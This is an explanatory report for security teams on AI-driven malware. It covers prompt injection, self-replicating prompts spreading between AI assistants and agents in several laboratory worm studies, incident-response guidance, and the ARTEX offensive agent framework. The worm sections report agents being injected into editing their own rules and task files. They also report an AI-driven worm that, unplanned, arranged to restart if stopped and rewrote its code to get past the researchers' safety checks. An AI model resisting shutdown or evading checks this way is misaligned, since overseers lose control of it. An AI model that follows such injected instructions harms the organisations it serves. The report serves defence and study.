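# Monitoring and responding to AI-driven malware across many generative AI services

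## AI-driven malware and how security teams handle an incident

AI-driven malware is malicious software, or a set of malicious instructions, that uses a generative model to attack, adapt or spread. The term is loose and covers both a virus that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help and an email that contains no code but makes an AI office assistant leak a file. These attacks leave different traces in different places, so a defender who searches the wrong logs may find no sign of the attack.

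The search is harder in an organisation that runs several AI services, such as an assistant in its mail program, agents that write code, a chatbot for customers and a model on its own servers. A heterogeneous deployment like this combines services from different suppliers, with different models, permissions, logs and owners.

### Models, agents and injected text

A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of data and produces new text, code or images in response to an input, called a prompt. Language models, which take in text and produce text, matter most here. Many run on the servers of a model provider, a company that sells or gives access to them. Customers' software usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to each other. The provider can inspect the requests that pass through its servers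 and close the account behind them. Other models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run them without the developer seeing how they are used. Nobody is in a position to inspect all the requests to a downloaded model or close its users' accounts.

Generative models are also less predictable than ordinary software. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, points out that identical inputs may produce different outputs. An investigator who runs a suspicious email through the same assistant a day later may not see the behaviour that caused the alarm.

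An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending mail or running code. An assistant that sends replies is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts them is not. Each action goes through a tool call, a structured request from the model to another program. The agent also needs a non-human identity, which is an account, key or token that software uses in place of a person. GAO emphasizes autonomy, defining agents as systems that carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. Permissions probably matter more to a security team, because an agent that can read one folder and send nothing can do little harm, however independently it works.

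Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model treat it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it should work on as one sequence of text, with no dependable way to tell which parts it should follow as instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password, just a way to get text to the model, such as an email, a web page or a comment in source code.

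Many agents also have persistent memory, which consists of files or databases that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. This saves users from repeating information, but the memory can also store injected text. Closing the conversation does not delete a saved instruction, and the agent may act on it weeks later.

### Four kinds of AI-driven malware

In the simplest case, an attacker uses a model to help write malware before the attack begins, either through an account with a provider or on a private machine. The victim receives an ordinary program with no model in it and can't see how it was made, though the provider sometimes can. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, asked the Gemini model for help with a script that still contained the address of the group's command server and an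 encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the campaign. GAO summarises a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products and report the results.

If an attacker ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider would see any of this. Criminals' descriptions of their tools don't reliably show whether they run their own model or use a provider's. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

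Other malware calls a model while it runs and executes the code or commands that come back. Self-altering code is older than language models. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes polymorphic malware, which rewrites parts of itself whenever it spreads so that scanners looking for known patterns miss it. A model can generate such variations on demand, and it can run in several places. Google Threat Intelligence Group found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that called Gemini's API. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, called an open-weight model through the hosting platform Hugging Face. In both cases, the model's host can inspect the requests and the victim's network can record the connections. QUIETVAULT, which steals credentials, instead used AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer, so its requests could easily be mistaken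 for a developer's.

The security firm HYAS demonstrated a keylogger, a program that records typing, that obtained functions from ChatGPT at run time. It held them only in memory, so a scanner had no file with the returned code to examine. *Living Off the LLM* suggests that network intrusion detection or a blocklist of internet addresses could stop it. This is reasonable advice for a company that doesn't use OpenAI. Where staff use OpenAI all day, a block also cuts off the company's own services, and one more connection to the provider is easy to miss. Malware that uses a model on the device needs no outside connection to query it, so there is no such traffic to detect or block.

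A self-replicating prompt is injected text that makes a model copy it into output that other AI systems will read. The attacker supplies only the text, which the victim's own model processes, either on a supplier's servers or in the victim's building. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a laboratory worm (malware that spreads from system to system by itself) that travelled between AI email assistants. Antivirus software that looks for malicious programs won't detect such a prompt, because there is no program to find. Both the suppliers and the victim can see it if they keep the text that goes into and out of each assistant. Whether the text counts as malware hardly matters for containment, since each system that takes it in can pass it on.

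Agentic offensive frameworks direct AI agents through the stages of an intrusion, for authorised testing or for crime. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers several of them. CISA and the FBI now write "super intelligence" or "SI" agents for what most others call AI agents. The attacker runs the framework on a machine they control, but the model may be elsewhere. ARTEX, for example, has no model of its own and connects to commercial providers or to open-source models, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The victim can see scans, logins, commands and other traces that a human intruder would leave, but normally can't see the prompts. A commercial provider can see the prompts, but may struggle to tell a criminal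 from a paid tester using the same software.

A single campaign can combine all four kinds. An attacker's framework could write new code with one model, plant a program that calls another, and leave injected text for the victim's own AI assistant. The four kinds are therefore useful to defenders mainly as a guide to where evidence may be.

### Preparing, detecting, responding and recovering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance for incident response teams as SP 800-61 since 2004. The current version, SP 800-61r3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It reorganizes the guidance around the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary framework for managing security risk (NIST, 2024).

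The previous version, from 2012, arranged incident response in a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually finished handling them within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with the framework's six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response. Teams apply lessons to all six as soon as they learn them. Nelson and colleagues left out most technical procedure because they judged that the details change too often for one static document. A security team can learn from the revision who should hold authority and what should be ready, but not how to examine a particular AI assistant.

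It defines an event as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. A mail assistant that forwards a confidential contract because of injected text has therefore caused an incident, even though nobody broke in and no malicious program ran.

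People decide some matters badly in a hurry, so an organisation prepares by naming who may disconnect or shut down a system. It also maintains and tests backups, and makes sure that its systems produce logs, the records of what happened and when. Telemetry is the broader term for all the records that systems send to those who monitor them. At this stage, Nelson and colleagues also want contracts with suppliers to define who does what, including whether a supplier may deactivate a service on its own to contain an incident. They add that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than any one customer could, because it can compare events across all its customers.

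To detect attacks, security teams can use a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects scattered logs in one place and raises alerts. CISA advises keeping it on a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. Analysts use it to look for unusual activity and for indicators of compromise, which are traces of a known attack, such as a file hash or network address. A hash is calculated from a file's exact contents, so a program that a model rewrites for each victim has a new hash each time. Attackers can also reword injected text, which weakens it as an indicator. A SIEM cannot raise an alert about a prompt that no service recorded. Where automation cannot monitor a technology well enough, Nelson and colleagues recommend regular manual reviews of its logs, but these are slow compared with an automated attack.

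Once the team declares an incident, it prioritizes it by risk, not by order of arrival. Analysts reconstruct the sequence of events, look for the root cause and search for the same signs on systems that nobody has yet reported. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on other targets. The team also tries to establish who carried out the attack, which is called attribution. The guidance calls only for an attempt, and a team can stop an attack without knowing who is behind it.

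Containment stops an attack from spreading or doing further harm. Eradication removes everything that would let a contained attack start again, including malware, compromised accounts, and the weakness through which the attacker entered. For example, switching off an infected assistant contains the attack, but the attack can resume when an administrator switches the assistant back on if its memory still holds the injected instruction. Eradication therefore requires finding and removing that memory entry and every email that carries a copy of the instruction.

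Containment can be automatic, done by staff, or done by a third party authorised in advance. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automation but also let incident handlers choose actions by hand. They add that watching an attacker for longer yields better evidence but may give the attacker time to gain more access.

During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, check them for indicators of compromise before returning them to normal use, and write a report on what happened. They should also check an agent's memory, because a backup made after the injection would restore the attacker's text.

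NIST staff have questioned how well this guidance fits AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories, attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. They planned separate work on each. A self-replicating prompt is an attack on AI, while a criminal's use of an offensive framework is misuse, and one intrusion could involve both. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, added that SP 800-61r3 does not assume that defenders use AI, and asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks.

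### An invented company with four AI services

Brackwater is a fictional industrial pump manufacturer with 900 employees. It bought its AI services one at a time, each chosen by a different department. Office staff use a mail assistant from supplier A, which can search mailboxes and send messages. Developers use coding agents from supplier B. The customer chatbot is Brackwater's own software that uses supplier C's API, and it can open support tickets. Engineers run an open-weight model on a company server to search old service reports.

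| Service | What it logs | Who owns it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant (supplier A) | User, time and action, sent to Brackwater's SIEM; prompt text stays with supplier A | IT department | IT administrators; supplier A |
| Coding agents (supplier B) | Commands and file changes, on each developer's laptop; prompt text stays with supplier B | Software department | Each developer, on one laptop; IT administrators, by revoking keys; supplier B |
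| Customer chatbot (supplier C's API) | Full conversations, in a customer service database; supplier C also keeps requests | Customer service | The web team; supplier C |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Server starts and errors; no prompts or answers | Two engineers | Those two engineers; IT administrators, by disconnecting the server |

The mail assistant and the coding agents have persistent memory, while the chatbot and the self-hosted model start fresh each session. Only the mail assistant's action log reaches the SIEM. Nobody at Brackwater has explicit authority to switch off all four services at once.

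Suppose a stranger types a prompt injection into the chatbot. The chatbot copies it into a support ticket, and the ticket goes out by email. The mail assistant summarises the email for a developer, who passes the summary to a coding agent. Customer service has the original conversation, supplier A has the text that its assistant processed, and the developer's laptop has the commands that the agent ran. The SIEM shows only routine activity, with one employee's assistant summarising one email.

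There are three views on what a company like Brackwater needs most. The first is that it should carry out established security practices faster, because attackers who use AI still rely on familiar techniques and weaknesses. The second is that it should monitor the AI layer itself (prompts, memory and tool calls), because an attack made of text may look harmless in every other log. The third is that model providers should detect and cut off attacks, because they can compare activity across many customers and close the accounts attackers depend on.

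## How malware spread through AI agents in laboratory tests

The four worms described here ran only on systems that their makers controlled. Three were text that travelled from one AI assistant or agent to the next, and the fourth was a program that used a language model to break into ordinary computers. A hop is a transfer from an infected system to a new one, and a worm that makes several hops in a row can keep spreading without help from the attacker.

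### Morris II: from one inbox to the next

Morris II ran on models from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the later worms build on the same idea. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used it to attack a mail assistant they had written themselves. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it kept old emails in a database and looked up related ones before writing. An embedding algorithm turned each email into a list of numbers, and the assistant gave the model the emails whose numbers were closest to those of the current task as background.

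One message spreads like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains a self-replicating prompt.
2. The employee's assistant stores the email in its database, as it does with all incoming mail. Nothing harmful has happened yet.
3. A colleague writes to the employee about something else. The assistant searches its database for related emails, and the attacker's email is among the results.
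4. The model reads the search results together with the colleague's message. It drafts a reply that also contains private details from the other emails and a copy of the prompt.
5. The employee sends the reply. The colleague's assistant stores it, so a second database now holds the prompt.

The attacker does nothing after the first email and doesn't receive the stolen details, because the prompt affects what the assistant writes but not where the email goes. The harm is that private information reaches colleagues and customers.

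To measure the spread, Cohen and colleagues used the mailboxes of 20 employees in the Enron collection, a set of real company emails that researchers often use. They put 100 emails and one copy of the worm in each database, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 emails. When the assistant supplied 20 stored emails as background, about one reply in five contained both the prompt and private data. The rate was similar when the model expanded an employee's draft, but lower when it wrote a new email from only a subject line, because the search found the worm less often.

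How the worm email began strongly affected how often the assistant's search found it. In a test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found a version that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77% of the time, but one that opened with general praise only about 20% of the time. An attacker who tailors the email to one company can therefore expect it to spread further there.

Another test followed the worm through chains of 20 employees. It assumed that every assistant had already retrieved the worm, so it measured only whether the model would keep copying it. The success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm almost every time through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate had fallen to 64% by the last. In a real chain, each assistant's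 search would also have to retrieve the worm, so any single email would be much less likely to start a long chain. But an employee sends many emails, and one in five may be enough for the worm to keep spreading.

The stolen data was not very accurate. When Cohen and colleagues had the model collect email addresses from ten emails, 26% of the addresses it listed were not in the emails. The model had often made up an address from a person's name. After a leak like this, a company would have to check the leaked list against the original emails before deciding whom to warn.

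Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies of the prompt, so a reworded copy that still worked would have counted as a failure. In that respect, their figures are too low. However, they also assumed that employees would send what the assistant drafted, even though the added text was in plain view. An attacker can hide the prompt with invisible characters, but anyone who read the draft would still see the private details. The researchers did not attack any commercial mail assistant.

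### AgentWorm: a worm in an agent's own instructions

The mail assistant in Morris II read the worm's prompt only when a search happened to find it. Many newer agents read their standing instructions from files at the start of every session, so they would also read a worm in one of those files every time.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how malware spreads through AI agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people run on their own computers to connect a model to its tools, memory and messages. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active instances and works with over 50 messaging services. Its agents can run commands, browse the web and manage files. The study first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*.

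OpenClaw agents keep their operating rules in a workspace file called AGENTS.md, which they can edit. The worm used prompt injection to make an agent add a harmful task that would run at every start, along with a rule to pass the worm on whenever the agent posted in a shared channel. This worked because the model often mistook a request from another agent for a legitimate change of settings.

An infected agent could pass on the worm by sharing a link to a web page, by recommending an add-on (called a skill in OpenClaw) from a public marketplace, or by posting the instructions directly. The harmful task was to collect information about the computer, use up its resources, or fetch new orders from an address the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues tested each combination of method and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

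| Model | Web link | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

A trial succeeded if the worm got into the second agent's file, ran its task after a restart and appeared in that agent's next post. The 63% success rate therefore covers spread from an agent the researchers had infected by hand to a second agent, plus an attempt to spread further.

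GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted links and direct messages fairly well, but accepted the add-on about nine times in ten. An organisation that picks a cautious model may gain little if its agents can install add-ons from a public marketplace.

The worm could also make up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight conversational turns. It succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first attempt in 54% of trials, and within three attempts in 78%. If a log shows an agent refusing a strange request to change its own rules, the security team should probably expect more requests, and should check the other agents in the same channel.

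In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none removed the worm on its own over five restarts. Some agents also carried the worm without showing the expected symptoms, and Zhang and colleagues call these asymptomatic carriers. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the harmful task in only 48% because it often refused suspicious commands at startup. A security team that looks only for harmful commands would miss such agents, which could go on infecting others.

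Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. The average chain lasted 4.8 hops with add-ons, 4.1 with links and 3.0 with direct messages. Links and add-ons lasted longer because each agent only had to pass on an address or a name, while the full instructions stayed unchanged on a server. In a direct message, the model had to rewrite the instructions at every hop, which gradually weakened them. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer, with vaguer directions. These results probably overstate how far the worm would spread, since the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, was also the easiest to infect.

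The original worm did not work on Hermes Agent, a framework from a different developer, because the framework's scanner blocked all of the worm's add-ons. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the add-ons to get past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, again on MiniMax-M2.5. Both frameworks had the weakness, but an attacker would have had to prepare for each.

All the OpenClaw agents ran on one computer with default settings and talked over a simulated channel. There was no other conversation to distract them and no person who might have wondered why an agent was asking others to edit their rules. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and fail more often. They used the laboratory rates to estimate how a worm could spread through all 40,000 instances.

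### Worms that pass between different frameworks

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang asked whether a worm could move between frameworks without being adapted to each one. They tested three open-source frameworks, which they did not name because they were still working with the maintainers on fixes. They connected the agents through Slack and Telegram, using only their own accounts.

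Zha and Wang began with a program that searched each framework's source code for places where an agent could save text that its model would later read. It found 31 such places. In 26 of them, the text went into the user prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the current request. In the other five, it went into the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. The models followed the worm's instructions more often when they were in the user prompt, which is a little surprising because developers train models to give the system prompt priority. Zha and Wang think models treat text in the user prompt as a direct order and text in the system prompt more as background.

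The worm spread through the files of pending tasks that these agents read at set intervals to work unattended. The first agent read the attacker's message and saved the instructions in its task file. When it next read the file, it posted a message in a shared channel. Another agent read that message and saved the instructions in its own task file, and the cycle repeated. The worm completed three hops within each framework and three hops in a chain that crossed between them, with no human action needed after the first message.

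In one test, an infected agent with few permissions got around its limits by messaging an agent that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. In another, an infected agent read its own configuration and workspace files and sent the contents to an outside channel. Turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it saved in a file. When file writing was turned off instead, the worm could still spread but did not persist.

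#### Why it matters whether the text survives a summary

Agents on the same framework can share an add-on or a file, which keeps the worm's text intact. Services from different suppliers can often exchange only ordinary language, and each may shorten or reword what it passes on. At Brackwater, for example, an injection typed into the chatbot reaches the coding agent only after the mail assistant has summarised it. A mixed deployment might therefore be safer than a uniform one, since direct messages in AgentWorm became less effective when models rewrote them.

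Zha and Wang tested that hope by automatically optimising the worm's text so that its purpose would survive summarising, paraphrasing and compression. Although the exact wording often changed, the optimised text kept its instructions to persist and spread better than ordinary text did, by an amount they don't specify.

Brackwater therefore can't rely on the mail assistant's summary to make an injection harmless. Each service may hold a different version of the injection, so investigators can't rely on searching every log for the same phrase. They would have to work out what each service passed on, to which service, and when. A link or an add-on's name is easier to trace, since it usually has to stay the same to work.

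The study gives good evidence that a worm can cross between frameworks, but little evidence of how often one would succeed. Most results are just a tick for each framework, without the number of trials. Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report that both complied 100% of the time. They suggest that a worm could reach all connected agents within minutes if the agents wake up often enough, but they give no measured times.

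### A worm that planned its own attacks

In the first three studies, the victim's own AI systems carried out the attack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that needs no AI assistant on the victim's side, and reported it in June 2026 in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It used a language model to examine each computer and work out how to attack it, whereas ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, for example, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a known flaw, and installing the patch for that flaw was enough to stop the worm.

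The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. No model provider was involved. Much of the worm's ability came from the software around the model. This software divided the attack into stages, recorded what had failed, supplied relevant guidance and included ready-made tools for installing new copies.

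Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers). The machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one weakness, such as an outdated program or a default password. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, starting from one infected machine and giving the worm no further help.

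On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies. Fortune's *a new ai powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reported that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the network. This matches the paper's figure of 73.8%, which seems to come from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses. The 23.1 machines are 70% of all 33.

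The worm succeeded mostly through repeated attempts. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine worked, and mistakes in the attack code caused about two-thirds of the failures. But the worm had many copies, and each could try again with a different approach. All 15 attempts on the easiest machine succeeded, compared with only 1 of 54 on one of the hardest.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues had given it published information about the flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, so it did not discover them itself. The result is still bad news for organisations that take weeks to install a patch, since a worm like this could use a new advisory soon after it is published.

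#### What the worm needed to keep going

The worm needed vulnerable machines within reach, and all the machines on the test network were vulnerable. Each could connect to every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic separation between parts of the network would have limited the worm considerably.

The worm also needed passwords. To get into five of the machines, it had to find a login elsewhere on the network, and the researchers supplied logins for at least two others. In one run, they accidentally left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's package. The worm found the file, shared the passwords among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy, but they missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They left this run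 out of their averages, but it shows how eradication can fail. Changing the passwords would have slowed the second wave even with one copy still running.

Finally, the worm needed computing power. It is designed to capture machines with GPUs and run its model on them, but the evidence for this is less complete than the paper's summary suggests. In the 15 main runs, the model ran on 30 GPUs that the researchers provided outside the test network. Each copy of the worm sent its requests back through the copies before it to the first infected machine, so disconnecting that machine would probably have left all the others without a model.

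In a separate test of GPU capture, the team gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it installed and used its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the cycle has therefore worked, but the main experiments did not show a worm running entirely on stolen computing power. At Brackwater, it would probably look for the server that runs the self-hosted model, which logs no prompts.

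#### What the researchers left out

Guan and colleagues do not name the model, have not released the code, and leave out parts of the planning software and most of the tools. The worm had no means of hiding, such as encrypting its traffic or deleting logs. It connected to unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines and reused the same passwords, all of which ordinary monitoring could detect. It was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

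In two runs, the worm set itself up to restart automatically if someone stopped it, and in others it edited its own code to get around the researchers' safety checks. Nobody had planned either behavior. The network controls outside the machines still contained it. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers did not trust its logs and inspected each machine directly. An incident team should be equally suspicious of the records on a compromised machine.

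### The traces each worm would leave

No security team was trying to catch the worms in these experiments, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from how each worm worked.

| Worm | Carrier | What persists | What a defender could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (Cohen and colleagues) | Email text | A stored email in the assistant's database | The same block of text in incoming and outgoing mail; private details in unrelated replies |
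| AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues) | Links, add-ons and chat messages | New lines in the agent's rules file | A change to the rules file soon after an outside message; agents repeatedly posting the same link or add-on |
| Cross-framework worm (Zha and Wang) | Chat messages, possibly reworded at each hop | An entry in the agent's task file | A change to the task file, then a message at the next scheduled run that no user asked for |
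| Adaptive network worm (Guan and colleagues) | A program that copies itself between computers | Running copies, stolen passwords and sometimes an automatic restart | Network scans, unusual ports, new login keys, one password on many machines, unexplained GPU use |

Only the network worm leaves most of its traces in the network and login records that security teams already check. To detect the other three, a team would need the text that went through its assistants or a history of changes to its agents' files, and Brackwater's SIEM receives neither.

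### Why a real network could turn out differently

The headline results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Morris II's 20% is a share of emails, AgentWorm's 63% is a share of trials, and the network worm's 70% is a share of machines. None of these figures is the chance that a given company would suffer an outbreak.

The researchers also made sure that each worm had suitable targets. Every mailbox in the main Morris II test already contained the worm, the OpenClaw agents had their default settings, and every machine on the test network had a weakness. In a real company, a worm might spend most of its time on systems it cannot infect. A user could also read a draft before sending it, or an administrator could notice strange traffic. The experiments don't show how often that would happen.

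Real attackers would also have some advantages, because they could hide their traffic, use a stronger model and adjust the worm after it failed. Guan and colleagues expect small models to make fewer coding mistakes as they improve, and these mistakes were the most common reason for failure in their tests. A similar worm could therefore do more than this deliberately limited prototype did.

None of the four teams tested a mixture of commercial services, which is the biggest gap for a company like Brackwater. They attacked software they had written themselves, open-source frameworks or ordinary computers. Suppliers of commercial assistants may filter incoming text, restrict what an assistant can send or ask the user to confirm an action. Whether a worm could get through supplier A's mail assistant and then supplier B's coding agents depends on controls like these, which the experiments did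 not include.

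## AI-driven attacks outside the laboratory, 2025 to 2026

Most known AI-driven attacks have looked like ordinary intrusions carried out unusually fast. People choose the targets and direct AI agents, which use techniques that security teams already know. Such attacks became much more visible in the second half of 2026, largely because of a free framework called ARTEX. In 2025, the main novelty was malware that called an AI model while it ran, some of which came from researchers.

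### Malware that called a model in 2025

In early 2025, according to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, attackers used generative AI mainly to work faster, for example to write code or draft phishing emails in several languages. State-sponsored groups also experimented with Gemini and other models, but mostly failed to get around the safeguards or gain new abilities.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, after government officials received it as an email attachment. The program used commands from an AI model to collect details about the computer and copy documents. The team linked it to APT28 with moderate confidence.

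PromptLock got more attention but was never used in an attack. The security firm ESET found it in August 2025 on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). It used an open-weight model to write the scripts that searched for, copied and encrypted files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded during testing.

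PROMPTFLUX was malware that used Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it. It was not a university project, but it was not ready for use in an attack either. Its developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new version, and Google found no sign that it could break into a network.

| Program | Where the model ran | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug, also called PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face | Attacks on Ukraine |
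| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Theft of credentials in real attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini API | Experimental, with no known victim |
| PromptLock | A server for open-weight models | University prototype |

In a count from August 2026, 97% of 405 samples of AI-enabled malware had turned up only in research repositories. About a dozen had been seen anywhere else. This suggests that prototypes still outnumber malware used in attacks, and it is a good reason to doubt headlines claiming that AI malware is widespread.

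But the count of samples is a poor guide to how many organisations face AI-driven attacks, because a single sample can hit many victims. An attacker who runs agents on their own server may leave no AI-enabled file on the victim's computers, and a prompt injection is only text. The most serious attacks of 2026 would therefore hardly appear in the count.

### Two package worms that needed no model

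Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread in November 2025 through npm, a public library where developers download packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access tokens and posted them publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which then infected other developers who installed them.

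The worm followed a fixed script and used no model. It spread quickly because developers install packages automatically and keep powerful credentials on their computers. Mini Shai-Hulud, a related worm from 2026, did not need a model to spread either, but it is relevant here because it left start-up hooks in the settings of coding agents.

A hook is a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. A developer who had deleted the infected package could therefore restart the malicious code by opening the coding agent again. AgentWorm also ran at start-up, but it needed a model to follow its instructions. The software runs a hook without involving the model, so a more cautious model gives no protection.

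At Brackwater, such a hook would sit in a settings file on a developer's laptop, and nothing about it would reach the SIEM. Removing the package and changing the stolen passwords would leave the hook in place. If the settings file belonged to a shared project, colleagues who opened the project might run the hook too.

### How ARTEX reached attackers

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which someone with the owner's permission tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The FBI has evidence of malicious use since at least August, so attackers took it up quickly whichever date is right.

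The user connects ARTEX to a model and describes a goal in ordinary language. The framework then divides the work among specialised agents and turns their plans into commands, with little further input from the user.

The FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, on installations that attackers controlled. The models were capable enough, fairly cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as penetration testing. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, so the victim can't tell from the framework alone which provider, if any, might have a record of the attack.

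On 8 October 2026, Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub. In a statement there, the developer denied any link to the attacks, called them contrary to the tool's purpose, and said that ARTEX would become closed-source. By then other people had copies. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed two people who still offered it for download. One, who goes by Racem, argued that deleting the maintained version would remove its fixes without removing the capability. The other, Jiwoo Jung, runs technology at an AI marketing company. In early November, a user whose service had been attacked with ARTEX asked Jung to take down or restrict the project. Jung kept it up, pointed to its terms on authorised use and suggested that the user go to the police.

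Racem's argument is hard to rebut for any single copy, but it would apply equally to every other copy, and together the copies keep the tool easy to find. People have also published offensive security tools for decades, and defenders use them to test their own systems. Jung thinks the change is in how fast an attack moves and how much skill it takes.

#### How many copies are running

ARTEX users control it through a web console, and many leave it visible to the internet. Every console has the same favicon, even in renamed versions, so researchers can find and count the exposed ones.

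The security firm Intezer counted ARTEX consoles in scans from 1 June to 24 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 consoles, of which 831 had appeared before the code was withdrawn. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 each week after the withdrawal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the count.

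The withdrawal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the increase. Someone published an English translation on GitHub the same day, which made ARTEX accessible to many more people, and news coverage of the attacks then made it more widely known. On 20 November, a week after the FBI warned about ARTEX, the translation was gaining a new copy about every two minutes. Some of those copies surely belonged to defenders who wanted to examine it.

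Other counts are lower because they cover a single moment rather than several months, and the typical console stayed reachable for only eight days. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported that the internet-scanning firm Censys found 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles in early November, and the FBI's notice gives more than 1,600 for about the same time. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a console twice if the console moved to a new address. None of these figures include consoles behind a firewall.

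Researchers and authorised testers also run ARTEX, so none of these totals is a count of attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations were used alongside other malicious tools. That is some evidence of bad intent, but it doesn't show what the rest were used for.

### What attackers did with ARTEX

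#### South Korean finance

The FBI's notice of 13 November describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. This is the clearest figure for harm in the case because it counts people whose data was taken. Attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, according to Greig, and the attacks became national scandals in both countries.

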